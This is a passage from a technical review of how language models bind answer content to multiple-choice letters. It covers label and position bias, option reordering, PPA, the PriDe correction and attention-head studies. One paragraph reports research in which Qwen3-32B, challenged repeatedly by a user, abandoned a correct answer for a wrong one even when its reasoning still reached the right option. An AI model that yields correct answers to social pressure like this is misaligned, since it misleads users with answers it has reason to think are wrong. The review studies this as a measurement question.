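Base models' written answers matched their scored letters less often, on 60% to 93% of prompts. For Gemma-2-2B, the match rate was only 56% in a check of 40 questions, because the model often began with a newline. The choice of method affected one of the study's findings. Chat training made OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, significantly more likely to follow a misleading hint when measured by letter scores (p = 0.04), but the increase was not significant when measured by written answers (p = 0.21).

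High agreement means the letter scores are a fair substitute for what these models write, but it doesn't show that the models bind answers to letters well. A model that settles on yellow but loses its link to C can give "A" the highest score and also write "A", which counts as perfect agreement.

### Right content beside the wrong letter

A reply such as "A. yellow" is direct evidence of a binding failure, because the model writes the right answer next to another option's label. Such replies seem to be rare. Molfese and colleagues hand-annotated 1,000 replies from eight chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found two replies that paired an option's text with the wrong label and 23 that gave conflicting answers. With only two cases, the true rate of mislabeled replies could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%.

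But this count probably misses most binding failures. It can't detect them in replies that are just a letter. If the model adds the option's text after the letter, it can copy that text from the list, so a model that meant yellow but wrote "A" is likely to continue with "grey". The mistake then looks like missing knowledge. Replies that state the answer's content before the letter are more informative, and models that reason before answering produce many of them.

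Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, checked such reasoning by hand. They turned 300 school maths problems into five-option questions whose last option was "Something else". In one version this was the right answer to a fifth of the questions, and in another it was never right. The table gives the percentage of replies with fully correct reasoning and the percentage with the correct option:

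| Model | Reasoning, a fifth | Option, a fifth | Reasoning, never | Option, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 89.5 | 93.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 54.9 | 54.3 | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-8B | 81.0 | 66.7 | 81.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama-1B | 47.0 | 11.7 | 46.3 | 10.7 |

Most of the 14-point gap between Llama-8B's reasoning and its choice of option disappears when "Something else" is never the correct answer. The model often calculated the right number, failed to find it in the list and picked a nearby number instead of "Something else". These errors come from misunderstanding that option and have little to do with binding. Song and colleagues also found replies that converted units incorrectly and replies that never named an option.

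Llama-1B is a better candidate, because its gap of about 35 points remains in both versions. But guessing letters at random would have scored 20%, so its score of 11% suggests that many of its replies contained no usable letter.

### Reasoning models

There seems to be no published figure for how often models trained to reason at length reach the right content and then give the wrong letter. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) has the nearest measurement. It removed the final answer from each reasoning trace and had another model, Llama-4-Scout, decide which option, if any, the rest of the trace supported. On English questions about history, politics and general facts, the trace did not support the final letter in 0.91% of cases for Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and 2.16% with it off.

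A binding failure also requires the final letter to be wrong. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B got 11.9% of the English questions wrong, and the trace failed to support the letter in 3.4% of those, or about 0.4% of all answers. With thinking off, the same calculation gives about 1.2%. These figures include inconclusive traces and traces that support a different wrong option, so the share of true binding failures should be lower. The figures are also rough, because Llama-4-Scout chose the same option as human annotators in only 62.5% of 24 test cases.

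Rates were much higher in some other languages, up to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-32B in Korean. Ovalle and colleagues translated those traces into English before judging them, so translation errors may account for part of the increase.

When a model's reasoning and final answer disagree, sometimes the reasoning is wrong. *CORA* (2026) reports widespread disagreement in models that reason about images, but the final answer was correct more often than the answer implied by the reasoning. A binding failure would produce the opposite pattern, with the right answer in the reasoning and the wrong letter at the end.

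Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found many correct reasoning traces followed by wrong answers when a user challenged the model. They asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer up to eight times. On two multiple-choice sets, when the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still reached the right option about half the time. In one case the trace ended with "The answer is C", but the reply gave D and D's text.

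This resembles a binding failure, but the model changed the content along with the letter. The same thing happened in 55.1% of first switches when Li, Krishnan and Padman removed the options and asked for short written answers, so the letters can't be the main cause. They also found that, immediately after the reasoning, the correct letter was still the most probable one in 84% of the cases where a correct trace led to a wrong answer. Scoring the most probable letter would have marked the model right in those cases, even though the user received a wrong answer.

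## Tests in which the prompt already contains the answer

When a model gives the wrong letter on an exam question, it may not know the answer. Researchers can rule out this cause by putting the answer in the prompt. The corn question, for example, says that corn is yellow and then asks for its colour. A model that still gives the wrong letter may have failed to copy the word, find it in the list or link it to its label, or it may favour another letter.

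### Chinchilla and the repeated token

Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that ask only which option is the same as a given token. Here is one of them, with the spacing tidied:

```
Which of the following options corresponds to "concent"?
(A): "concent"
(B): "confir"
(C): "rout"
(D): "cand"
Answer: (
```

One test question uses "Concent", a word fragment from Chinchilla's vocabulary, so answering it requires no facts. Of the three sizes of Chinchilla tested, only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance.

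The smaller models' loss gives a better idea of how they failed. Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gives to the correct letter. The smaller models' loss was ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as if they had always given each of the four letters 25%. It would have been higher if they had put much probability on other tokens or had a strong label bias. For example, a model that always gave "A" 70% and the other letters 10% each would have a loss of about 1.82 if the correct answers were spread evenly. The smaller Chinchillas therefore followed the prompt's format and had no strong label bias, but they couldn't identify the correct letter.

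This fits the suspicion that the 7-billion-parameter model knew more than its letter choices on MMLU showed. But the test never asked for the word itself, so the smaller models may have failed to find the matching option rather than to give its letter. Lieberum and colleagues also suggest that the skill appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard to learn.

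### Copying a colour

The corn question comes from Copying Colors from Context, or Colors, a test that Wiegreffe and colleagues built from a list of objects with typical colours. It has 105 test questions and three worked examples. The wrong options are chosen at random from the ten colours in the list. Every model gave the right colour on every question when asked for the word, so Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute any errors with letters to the lettered format.

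The right colour appears at each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always gives the same letter scores 25%. The test was also run with the labels Q, Z, R, X and 1, 2, 3, 4, and each model's reported score is its lowest across the three sets of labels. Many of the models still got everything or nearly everything right, but a few did not.

An earlier version of the paper, from July 2024, gives exact scores for some older models. It used two options per question, so guessing would score 50%. These are the accuracies in percent, depending on where the right colour stood:

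| Model | Right colour at A | Right colour at B |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B | 97 | 52 |
| Olmo-7B-SFT | 100 | 99 |
| Olmo v1.7 7B | 99 | 99 |
| Llama2-7B | 100 | 97 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 98 | 92 |
| Llama2-13B | 100 | 100 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 100 | 100 |

Olmo-7B, a predecessor of OLMo-2, is the clear failure. It always gave the right colour in words, but when that colour was at B, it chose "A" almost half the time. Label bias explains much of this but not all of it. A model that ignored the colours would choose "A" equally often whether or not it was right. Olmo-7B chose it 97% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so it did link colours to letters, but weakly. With the labels C and D, its scores were 93% and 54%, so its bias was probably more toward the first option than toward the letter A.

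*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace computations inside models, extended Colors to 260 questions with four options each. The models saw no worked examples and wrote their answers freely. On a test set of 50 questions, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B got every question right, and Llama-3.1-8B got 92%. The Qwen model has about a fourteenth as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, so a model doesn't need to be large to match a word to its letter.

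GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, scored 6%. This is far below the 25% expected from guessing among the letters, which suggests that the model usually wrote something other than one of those letters. Its score therefore provides little evidence about binding.

### Colours the model already knows

Wong and colleagues object that a model's weights may already store the fact that bananas are yellow, so the model could reach the right colour without using the sentence in the prompt. This matters for tracing how the model finds its answer, but it doesn't help explain a wrong letter, because the stored fact and the prompt both give yellow as the answer.

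Their own version leaves the object unnamed: "This object is white. What color is this object?" Mueller and colleagues include variants with false statements, such as that a banana is pink. These also separate copying from memory, but if yellow is one of the wrong options, a model may choose it from memory rather than answer from the prompt. Questions about an unnamed object avoid this problem.

### Word matching in Llama 3

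A post on the forum LessWrong, *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, describes a similar test on Llama 3 models. The model has to identify which option is a given word, with distractors as the other options. In another version of the test, the options come before the question.

Putting the question last makes the task harder in one respect, because the model cannot compare each option with the word as it reads the list. It has to recover the right letter afterwards. Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B got every question right in both orders.

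Llama 3.1-8B also matched words perfectly in both orders, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy science questions fell from 91.6% to 55.2% when the question came last. The model knew the same amount of science in both orders. It may have been unable to judge the options after it had already read them, or it may have judged them correctly but failed to link its answer to the right letter. Its perfect score on word matching makes the first explanation more likely, but only if linking a science answer to its letter is as easy as linking a repeated word.

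### Working back from accuracy to knowledge

Researchers could in principle use a matching test to correct a benchmark score. If a model almost always picks the right content on Colors, its accuracy there estimates how reliably it gives the letter that matches the content it picked. The calculation below illustrates the correction and doesn't come from any of these studies.

Let k be the share of questions on which a model picks the right content, including lucky guesses. Let b be the share of its choices that it maps to their own letter, and suppose that the rest fall evenly on the other three letters. The model can reach the correct letter by picking the right content and mapping it properly. It can also pick the wrong content, map it wrongly and land on the correct letter by chance. Its accuracy a is the sum of the two:

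```
a = kb + (1 − k)(1 − b)/3
```

With k = 0.6 and b = 0.9, this gives 0.54 + 0.013, or about 0.553. The model loses 6 points to binding failures and gets 1.3 back by luck. Solving for k gives:

```
k = (3a + b − 1) / (4b − 1)
```

An accuracy of 0.553 and a b of 0.9 lead back to k = 0.6. But the result depends heavily on b. For the same accuracy of 55.3%, the formula gives:

| Assumed b | Implied k |
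|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55.3% |
| 0.9 | 60.0% |
| 0.8 | 66.4% |
| 0.7 | 75.6% |
| 0.6 | 90.0% |

The formula treats k and b identically, so a model that picks the right content 90% of the time and maps it to the right letter 60% of the time gets the same score as one with the figures reversed. When b is 0.25, accuracy is 25% whatever k is, and no correction can recover k. The two smaller Chinchillas were roughly in this position, so their letter answers on MMLU gave almost no information about what they knew.

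Applying the formula to real scores can give impossible results. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 92% on Colors and 93% on ARC-Easy. If b is 0.92 on both, k on ARC-Easy is 101%. With only 50 colour questions, chance could easily explain this. Some of the errors on Colors may also not have been binding failures, or the model may have linked science answers to their letters more reliably than it linked colours to theirs.

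The assumption that errors fall evenly on the other letters is also doubtful. Olmo-7B's errors on Colors were nearly all "A", so its b was about 0.97 when the right colour was at A and 0.52 when it was at B. A single average of b would be misleading on any benchmark where the correct answers were spread unevenly across the letters.

### Whether the link holds on harder questions

The correction works only if b is the same on the easy test and the benchmark. The July 2024 version of the Colors paper allows a check of this because it tested the same models on two-option versions of MMLU and HellaSwag. The last column shows how often a model gave the same letter on a HellaSwag question after the two options swapped places. All figures are percentages.

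| Model | Colors | MMLU | HellaSwag | Same letter after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B-SFT | 100 | 71 | 83 | 15 |
| Olmo v1.7 7B | 99 | 68 | 53 | 94 |
| Llama2-7B | 99 | 66 | 59 | 68 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 95 | 68 | 72 | 42 |
| Llama2-13B | 100 | 72 | 77 | 23 |

Olmo v1.7 7B was almost perfect on Colors but close to chance on HellaSwag, where it answered "A" in both orders on 93.7% of the questions. With two options, the formula for k becomes (a + b − 1)/(2b − 1). Taking b = 0.99 from Colors gives k = 53%, which would mean the model could barely tell a sensible continuation from a bad one.

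Gu and colleagues tested the same model, under the name OLMo-7B-0424, on HellaSwag in the cloze format. It scored 80.1%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Missing knowledge alone therefore can't explain its near-chance score with letters. The model probably recognized the lettered format too, since the prompt included three worked examples and the model gave sensible letters on MMLU.

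As with Falcon-7B, the model may have failed either to bind its choice to a letter or to compare the options in a list. In the first case, b was much lower than on Colors. In the second, k was low for a reason unrelated to knowledge. Either way, the correction based on Colors gives a badly wrong estimate of what the model knows.

This also weakens a conclusion in the later version of the paper. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that many models score almost perfectly on Colors but much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, and they attribute the errors on those benchmarks to hard questions rather than binding failures. That may well be true for most of those models, which are newer than the ones in the table. But the conclusion depends on the assumption that a model that can link a colour to a letter can link any answer to one, and Olmo v1.7 7B is a reason to doubt this.

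Label bias alone could make b fall on harder questions. According to Zheng and colleagues, a bias changes the answer mainly when the model only weakly favours the right content. The same bias would therefore rarely change answers on Colors, where the right word is obvious, but could often change them on a difficult exam.

Wiegreffe and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They compared the logits of the option letters in the final version of Olmo 0724 7B, a later base model that does well on Colors. The gaps between these logits were smaller on the datasets where the model was less accurate, even on questions it got right.

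The size of the gap determines how much bias is needed to change the answer. If the right letter leads by 3 logits, it is about 20 times as probable as the next letter. A lead of 0.5 makes it only about 1.6 times as probable. An extra bias of 1 logit towards the second letter would change the answer when the lead is 0.5 but not when it is 3.

A model that is unsure which content is right should also be unsure which letter is right, even if it links the two perfectly, so a small gap isn't by itself evidence of weak binding. The measurements show that correct answers on hard questions are easier to overturn, but not how often the model picks the right content and then gives the wrong letter.

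A question's subject may matter as well as its difficulty. Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the internals of language models, describes harmful contexts in which an internal refusal signal stopped the attention heads that usually find the answer from attending to the correct option.

### Matching a word and judging an answer

The matching tests allow a shortcut that most exam questions don't. A model can find the option that repeats a word from the question and output its label, without judging whether it is a good answer. Wong and colleagues raise this problem about their own colour questions, where internal signals that seem to mark the correct colour may only mark the one that has already appeared. In a question about the Earth's core, the correct option need not appear in the question, so a model has to work out that iron is the best choice before it can look for its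 letter.

The options also differ in length. A colour is usually a single token right after its label, so none of the three tests measures whether a model can combine the many tokens of a HellaSwag sentence and link the result to a label much further back.

Even on Colors, a wrong letter doesn't prove a binding failure. When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked for the colour in words, they left out the list of options. The perfect scores on that version show the models could copy "yellow" from the sentence, but not that they could pick it out from a list with grey, blue and pink. The hybrid format, which lists the options but scores their text instead of their letters, would be a better control.

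There is some evidence that models choose the letter in similar ways whether they are matching an answer given in the prompt or judging which answer is correct. Lieberum and colleagues found that the largest Chinchilla used mostly the same internal components for the "concent" questions as for MMLU. Wong and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize the option a model would choose on ARC-Easy, and the same probe picked out the right colour perfectly in the middle and later layers of two models. The probe's success on ARC-Easy is therefore unlikely to have come only from spotting repeated words.

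But the models in both studies were already good at these tasks. A model can use the same components for a colour and a long sentence and still make more mistakes with the sentence. Passing one of these tests therefore shows only that a model can link a short, obvious answer to its letter. If a model fails, there is good reason to distrust its letters on harder questions.

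## Reordering the options and changing their labels

An experimenter can take any multiple-choice question and ask it again with the options in a different order, whereas matching tests need a question whose answer is already in the prompt. Reordering doesn't change what the model knows, so if the model chooses by content, it should pick the same answer, whatever letter it now has.

Reordering breaks a few questions, because an option such as "Both A and B" changes meaning when the other options move. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) went through three MMLU subjects by hand for *When Benchmarks are Targets* and rewrote such options before shuffling them.

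### Proportion of plurality agreement

Robinson and colleagues turned reordering into a score, the proportion of plurality agreement (PPA). A question with n options has n! possible orders, which makes 24 for four options. The experimenter asks the question in every order, notes the content behind each letter the model gives, and finds the content it chose most often:

```
PPA = orders in which the model picks its most-chosen content / n!
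```

The PPA for a dataset is the average over its questions.

If a model always answers "A" to the corn question, its PPA is 25%, because each colour is option A in 6 of the 24 orders. A model that picks the same colour in every order has a PPA of 100%, whether that colour is yellow or grey, because PPA ignores whether the answer is right. In the pizza example, GPT-3 preferred "A" in both of the orders shown. If it did the same in all six orders of the three foods, its PPA on that question would be 33%.

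The lowest possible PPA with four options is 25%, and random guessing usually gives a higher score. If a model picked at random in each of the 24 orders, the colour it happened to pick most often would have an average share of a little over a third. A PPA very close to 25% therefore suggests that the model is following a letter or a list position.

Robinson and colleagues measured PPA on 100 OpenBookQA questions. Codex and the larger of two InstructGPT models scored far above the rest, and GPT-3 scored about half as high. Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, did worse than GPT-3. Three models scored close to 25%: GPT-2, a GPT-2 with extra training on code, and the smaller InstructGPT. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised PPA across the models, with a noticeable gain for GPT-3.

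GPT-2's low score fits a later result. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 was right on almost every MMLU question whose answer was A and on almost none of the others.

### Why a low PPA doesn't prove a binding failure

Robinson and colleagues use PPA to compare how well models bind symbols, but a model's knowledge also affects PPA. Suppose a model links every option to its letter perfectly but is slightly biased toward A, with a prior of 0.31 for A and 0.23 for each other letter. Each letter's score is its prior times the probability of the content beside it, as in Zheng and colleagues' account of label bias.

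On a question the model knows fairly well, it might give the right option 0.40 and each of the others 0.20. The right option then scores at least 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.092, while a wrong option scores at most 0.20 × 0.31 = 0.062, when it is at A. The right option therefore wins in all 24 orders, and PPA is 100%. On a question the model knows nothing about, with the same binding and bias, every option gets 0.25, so the option at A always wins and PPA falls to 25%.

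Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which the content of the chosen option changes as the options rotate through the positions. Higher flip rates went with lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across pairs of model and benchmark. Part of this correlation arises because a model that changes its answer must be wrong in at least one order, which limits its accuracy, but the relationship also held where this limit had no effect. Within each pair, the questions that flipped tended to be those where the top two options had similar probabilities.

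In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) suspected that order matters mainly when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options. For each question, they used the correct answer to search for the best and worst order of the options. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84.2% with the worst orders to 97.3% with the best, and InstructGPT's ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%. An ordinary shuffle would not reach these extremes, and a model that always answered "A" would range from 0% to 100%.

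One of their examples asks what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale. Both models were uncertain, with "overpriced" and "expensive" as their top choices, and a person might be too. Reordering the options changed InstructGPT's answer on more than 60% of the questions where it changed GPT-4's, which could mean that the questions themselves are ambiguous. But InstructGPT was sensitive to order on so many questions that much of this overlap would occur by chance.

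A high PPA is easier to interpret, because a model with a PPA near 100% must be linking its choice to the right letter, even if the choice is wrong. If a model always chose yellow but gave the letter of the next option in the list, going back to A after D, its PPA would be only 33%, since each of the other three colours would follow yellow in 8 of the 24 orders.

### The letter or its place in the list

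Many experiments can't separate a model's preference for a letter from its preference for a position in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that some models avoid D, but D was always the last option.

Zheng and colleagues made two changes to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions. First they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. A preference for the first position would then be spread over all four letters. Then they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option, so it could still prefer a position but not a letter.

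They measured bias with RStd. The recall of a letter is the share of questions with their answer at that letter that the model gets right, and RStd is the standard deviation of the recalls. It is 0 if the model is equally accurate wherever the answer stands. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU:

| Labels | RStd | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A to D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 |
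| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed the bias and removing them nearly eliminated it, so the letters caused most of this model's bias. However, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and removing the letters slightly increased the bias of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on MMLU.

The second change removes both the preference for certain letters and the need to bind an answer to a letter, because the model answers with text. If GPT-3.5-turbo had often lost the link to the right letter and fallen back on a default one, as Xue and colleagues suggest biased models do, RStd would have dropped in the same way. The experiment traces the bias to the letters, but it can't show whether the bias or the weak binding came first.

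Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffled-letter test on 11 open models and called it inconclusive because the change in bias varied so much between models.

Moore and colleagues isolated the effect of the letters more directly. Their prompt had no question, and every option was the word "choice". They averaged the probability of each letter over all 24 orders of the labels, so no letter gained from its position. All five models they tested favoured A.

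But a preference seen in an empty list of options may not affect answers to real questions. Moore and colleagues also made a version of MMLU in which A is never correct. Mistral's accuracy fell from 39.3% on the ordinary test to 27.3% on this version, while Llama 3's fell only from 57.4% to 56.0%.

A recent study points towards position instead. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the options from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions, which forces a model to rely on clues in the options or guess. These are the shares of answers that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 gave to the first and last options under three sets of labels:

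| Labels | First option (%) | Last option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2 | 41.5 |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8 | 47.7 |
| Digits | 9.0 | 31.0 |

Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends more on an option's position than on its label. But the labels always ran in their usual order, so the first option always had the first symbol of its series. A model that avoids A, its Cyrillic counterpart and 1 would therefore produce the same figures as one that avoids the top of the list. Shuffling the labels would show which of the two this model avoids.

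### PriDe, an estimate of the bias and a correction

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), that works without knowing whether letters or positions are to blame. It starts from the same product of a prior and a content probability:

```
P(i | order) = prior(i) × P(content at i) / Z
```

Z is a constant that makes the four probabilities add up to 1. The experimenter rotates the options until each content has stood at each letter once, and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over these n rotations. Every content has then contributed equally to every letter, so any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior:

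```
prior(i) = softmax of [ (1/n) × Σ ln P(i | rotation r) ]
```

The sum runs over the rotations r, and softmax turns the four averages into probabilities. PriDe corrects an answer by dividing each letter's probability by that letter's prior and choosing the letter with the highest result.

PriDe would correct the invented corn example from earlier, in which a model gave yellow 0.5 and grey 0.3 but answered "A" because of its bias. If blue and pink get 0.1 each, the numbers are:

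| | A (grey) | B (blue) | C (yellow) | D (pink) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability divided by prior | 1.15 | 0.38 | 1.92 | 0.38 |

The answer changes from A to C, which is the option the model preferred on content.

Rotating the options in every four-option question would take four times as many model runs. PriDe rotates only a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applies the average prior from that sample to the rest, so the number of runs rises by about 15%. It doesn't require the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, and that the new answer was typically one of the model's original top two.

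If the assumption held exactly and the prior were right for each question, a corrected model would choose the same content in every order. Ok and colleagues found that real models still change their choice when the options are reordered. On benchmarks with at least three options, PriDe reduced the average accuracy gap between the best and worst letter for the correct answer from 16.7 points to 9.6, but the flip rate barely changed and accuracy rose by only half a point.

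Their explanation is that a count of letters mixes two things. If a model sticks to one content while the options rotate, it gives each letter once, so only questions that flip can make the count uneven. The unevenness of the whole count, measured as a standard deviation, is an exact product:

```
unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness on questions that flip
```

For example, one model might flip on 80% of questions and answer "A" about 44% of the time on those. Another might flip on only 20% but always answer "A" on them. Both would answer "A" 40% of the time overall. The first has a mild label bias and rarely gives a consistent answer, while the second has a strong bias that affects few questions. PriDe mainly evens out how often a model picks each letter on the questions where it flips.

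A fixed preference for certain letters therefore explains which letter a model switches to much better than why it switches. The remaining switches could come from preferences that differ from question to question, from judgements that depend on the order of the options, or from binding failures. Ok and colleagues didn't separate these causes.

They also tested a method that does reduce flips. It asks each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option's content. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, so some of the added stability was in wrong answers.

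### Order effects in current models

Small models are still very sensitive to option order. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) asked two small Qwen3 models 1,200 questions, each with its options in eight different orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model changed the content of its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did so on 55%.

One question was about what would be most useful at home during a power failure. When Khan and colleagues compressed the smaller model to 4 bits, it answered "A" in all four rotations, whichever option was in that position. Those answers didn't show which option the model favoured, but averaging each option's probability over the rotations put the correct one, "flashlights and extra batteries", first with 0.38, ahead of 0.24 for the runner-up.

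Averaging over four orders of the options raised the compressed model's accuracy across all the questions from 35.1% to 47.8%. The uncompressed model gained 5.3 points. The model therefore had useful information about the content in at least some of the cases where it gave the wrong letter. Averaging also smooths out inconsistent judgements, so label bias may not explain the whole gain.

Accuracy varies less from letter to letter in larger models, but the prompt also affects how much it varies. The 57-point gap that Li and colleagues found between the best and worst letters for Qwen3-1.7B came from a prompt with five worked examples. Without the examples, the gap was 15.3 points. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, adding them widened the gap from 1.6 points to 10.1. The examples may have favoured some letters, which would explain part of the bias.

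The gap also varies by language. With a prompt to think step by step, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Label bias would affect a model more in a language where it is less confident about the content, but these figures alone don't establish that this is the reason.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options had very small effects on strong models taking the US law school admission test. Across 1,037 questions, GPT-5 switched between right and wrong answers on 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7 and Claude Opus 4 on 11. Small models switched on 25% to 30% of questions, about equally often in each direction. The paper takes this balance as a sign that the small models were answering randomly and not by position.

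A random shuffle moves the correct answer into a favoured position about as often as out of one, so that conclusion doesn't follow. LSAT questions have five options. After a shuffle, a model that always answered "A" would go from right to wrong on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of them and from wrong to right on another 16%. The total of 32% would be close to what the small models showed, with the same balance between the two directions.

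Strong models can also clearly prefer certain positions when the content doesn't determine the answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asks models to choose between policies and randomizes the order each time. In two-option arms control scenarios, GPT chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. In scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, all three split their choices almost evenly between the two positions. Ovcharov reports that, with the exam questions hidden, Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last. A preference this large might not show up on a benchmark that is easy for the model.

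### New labels for the same options

Changing the labels while the options stay in place is a more direct test of the link between content and label. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, did this with five models. The table shows accuracy in percent on RACE-Middle, a set of reading questions from English exams for Chinese middle schools:

| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
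| Llama2-7B | 46.93 | 26.04 | 39.13 | 49.51 |
| Llama2-13B | 65.18 | 59.47 | 59.82 | 64.69 |
| Llama2-70B | 83.84 | 80.08 | 82.87 | 84.54 |
| Llama3-8B | 78.48 | 65.67 | 76.74 | 77.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.36 | 54.46 | 79.32 | 79.04 |

With Roman numerals, Mistral-7B lost 26 points and Llama2-7B fell almost to chance. Missing knowledge can't explain these drops, since the passages, questions and options were the same. An inability to compare options in a list can't explain them either, because the options were listed each time. Either explanation could still account for a difference between cloze and lettered scores.

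The gap between the best and worst labels was 23.5 points for Llama2-7B, 5.7 for Llama2-13B and 4.5 for Llama2-70B. On MMLU, the gap for Llama2-70B was 2.3 points. Size isn't the only factor, though. Llama3-8B had a smaller gap than Mistral-7B, which is about the same size.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may read "i" as the English pronoun, and they trace the sensitivity to labels to a small set of attention heads. A model might also not realize that it should answer with a Roman numeral, but showing the format didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues added a worked example for Llama2-7B, its accuracy rose to 54.25% with A–D but only to 30.06% with i–iv.

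The remaining explanations for most of the loss are that the models bound content to Roman numerals badly or that they strongly preferred one numeral. Counting how often a model chose each numeral would help to tell these apart. If most of the wrong answers were "i", label bias would be the more likely cause, while an even spread would point to a binding failure.

Some label changes have less effect. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 65.8% on MMLU with digits and 67.2% with letters. When Ovcharov gave Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro the full exam questions, replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones or digits changed their accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Unusual labels lower accuracy more. Alzahrani and colleagues found that symbols such as $ and # reduced the accuracy of all 11 models on MMLU, as did rare characters.

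### Telling the causes apart by the changed answers

PPA measures how often a model picks its most common answer, but not what it picks the rest of the time. If a model picks yellow in 18 of the 24 orders of the corn question, its PPA is 75%, whichever answers it picks in the other six.

If the model picked grey all six times, at several different letters, it was probably uncertain between two colours, and its binding may be perfect. If it answered "A" all six times, even as the colour at A changed, label bias is the better explanation. If it picked grey only when grey was at A, that is the mixture of uncertainty and bias that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe.

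In a binding failure, the model still favours yellow but doesn't reliably match it to its letter, so its six answers should follow neither one colour nor one letter. They might often fall on the option next to yellow. A model with a weak grasp of the question could also produce this pattern through random errors. The pattern would be much stronger evidence of a binding failure if the same model reliably chose yellow when it saw the same list and answered with an option's text.

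## Attention heads and layers that turn content into a letter

A model's changed answers can suggest that it lost the link between yellow and its letter, but they can't show where in the model this happened. Several research groups have traced the attention heads, MLP blocks and layers that lead from an option's text to the letter a model outputs. Most of them studied questions that the model got right, so their results explain successful binding much better than failed binding.

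### What the order of label and content rules out

In the corn question, "C" comes before "yellow", so the vector at "C" is the same whether the next word is "yellow" or "grey". An attention head therefore can't find the letter in the simplest way, by searching the four labels for one marked as correct.

A model could avoid this problem by copying the letter forward. The vector at "yellow" can include information about the "C" just before it, so a head at the final position that attends to the right colour could also read its letter from that vector.

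Alternatively, a model could bring information about the right option to the final position, where a head in a later layer would use it to find the matching label. The vector at "C" would only need to differ from the vectors at the other labels, and wouldn't have to contain any sign that C is correct.

A head could also find the answer by elimination, because the vector at each label can reflect the options before it. Lieberum and colleagues describe a rule by which a head ignores every label after the right answer and otherwise favours the label with the most wrong answers before it. If yellow, the right answer, is at C, the head would ignore D. A has no wrong answers before it, B has one and C has two, so the head would favour C even though the vector at "C" contains nothing about yellow. They suspect that one head in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla works roughly this way. The rule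 would probably fail on questions that ask for the best of several plausible options, because it requires the model to recognize a right answer before it has read the whole list.

### Content gatherers and correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues traced the largest Chinchilla's answers backwards from the letter. The logits come from the sum of everything that the components add to the residual stream at the final position, so it is possible to calculate, apart from a common scaling factor, what each component adds to each letter. They measured a component's direct effect like this:

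```
direct effect = logit it adds to the correct letter
                − average logit it adds to A, B, C and D
```

Subtracting the average removes components that raise the scores of all four letters equally. Those components help the model answer with a letter but don't help it choose which one.

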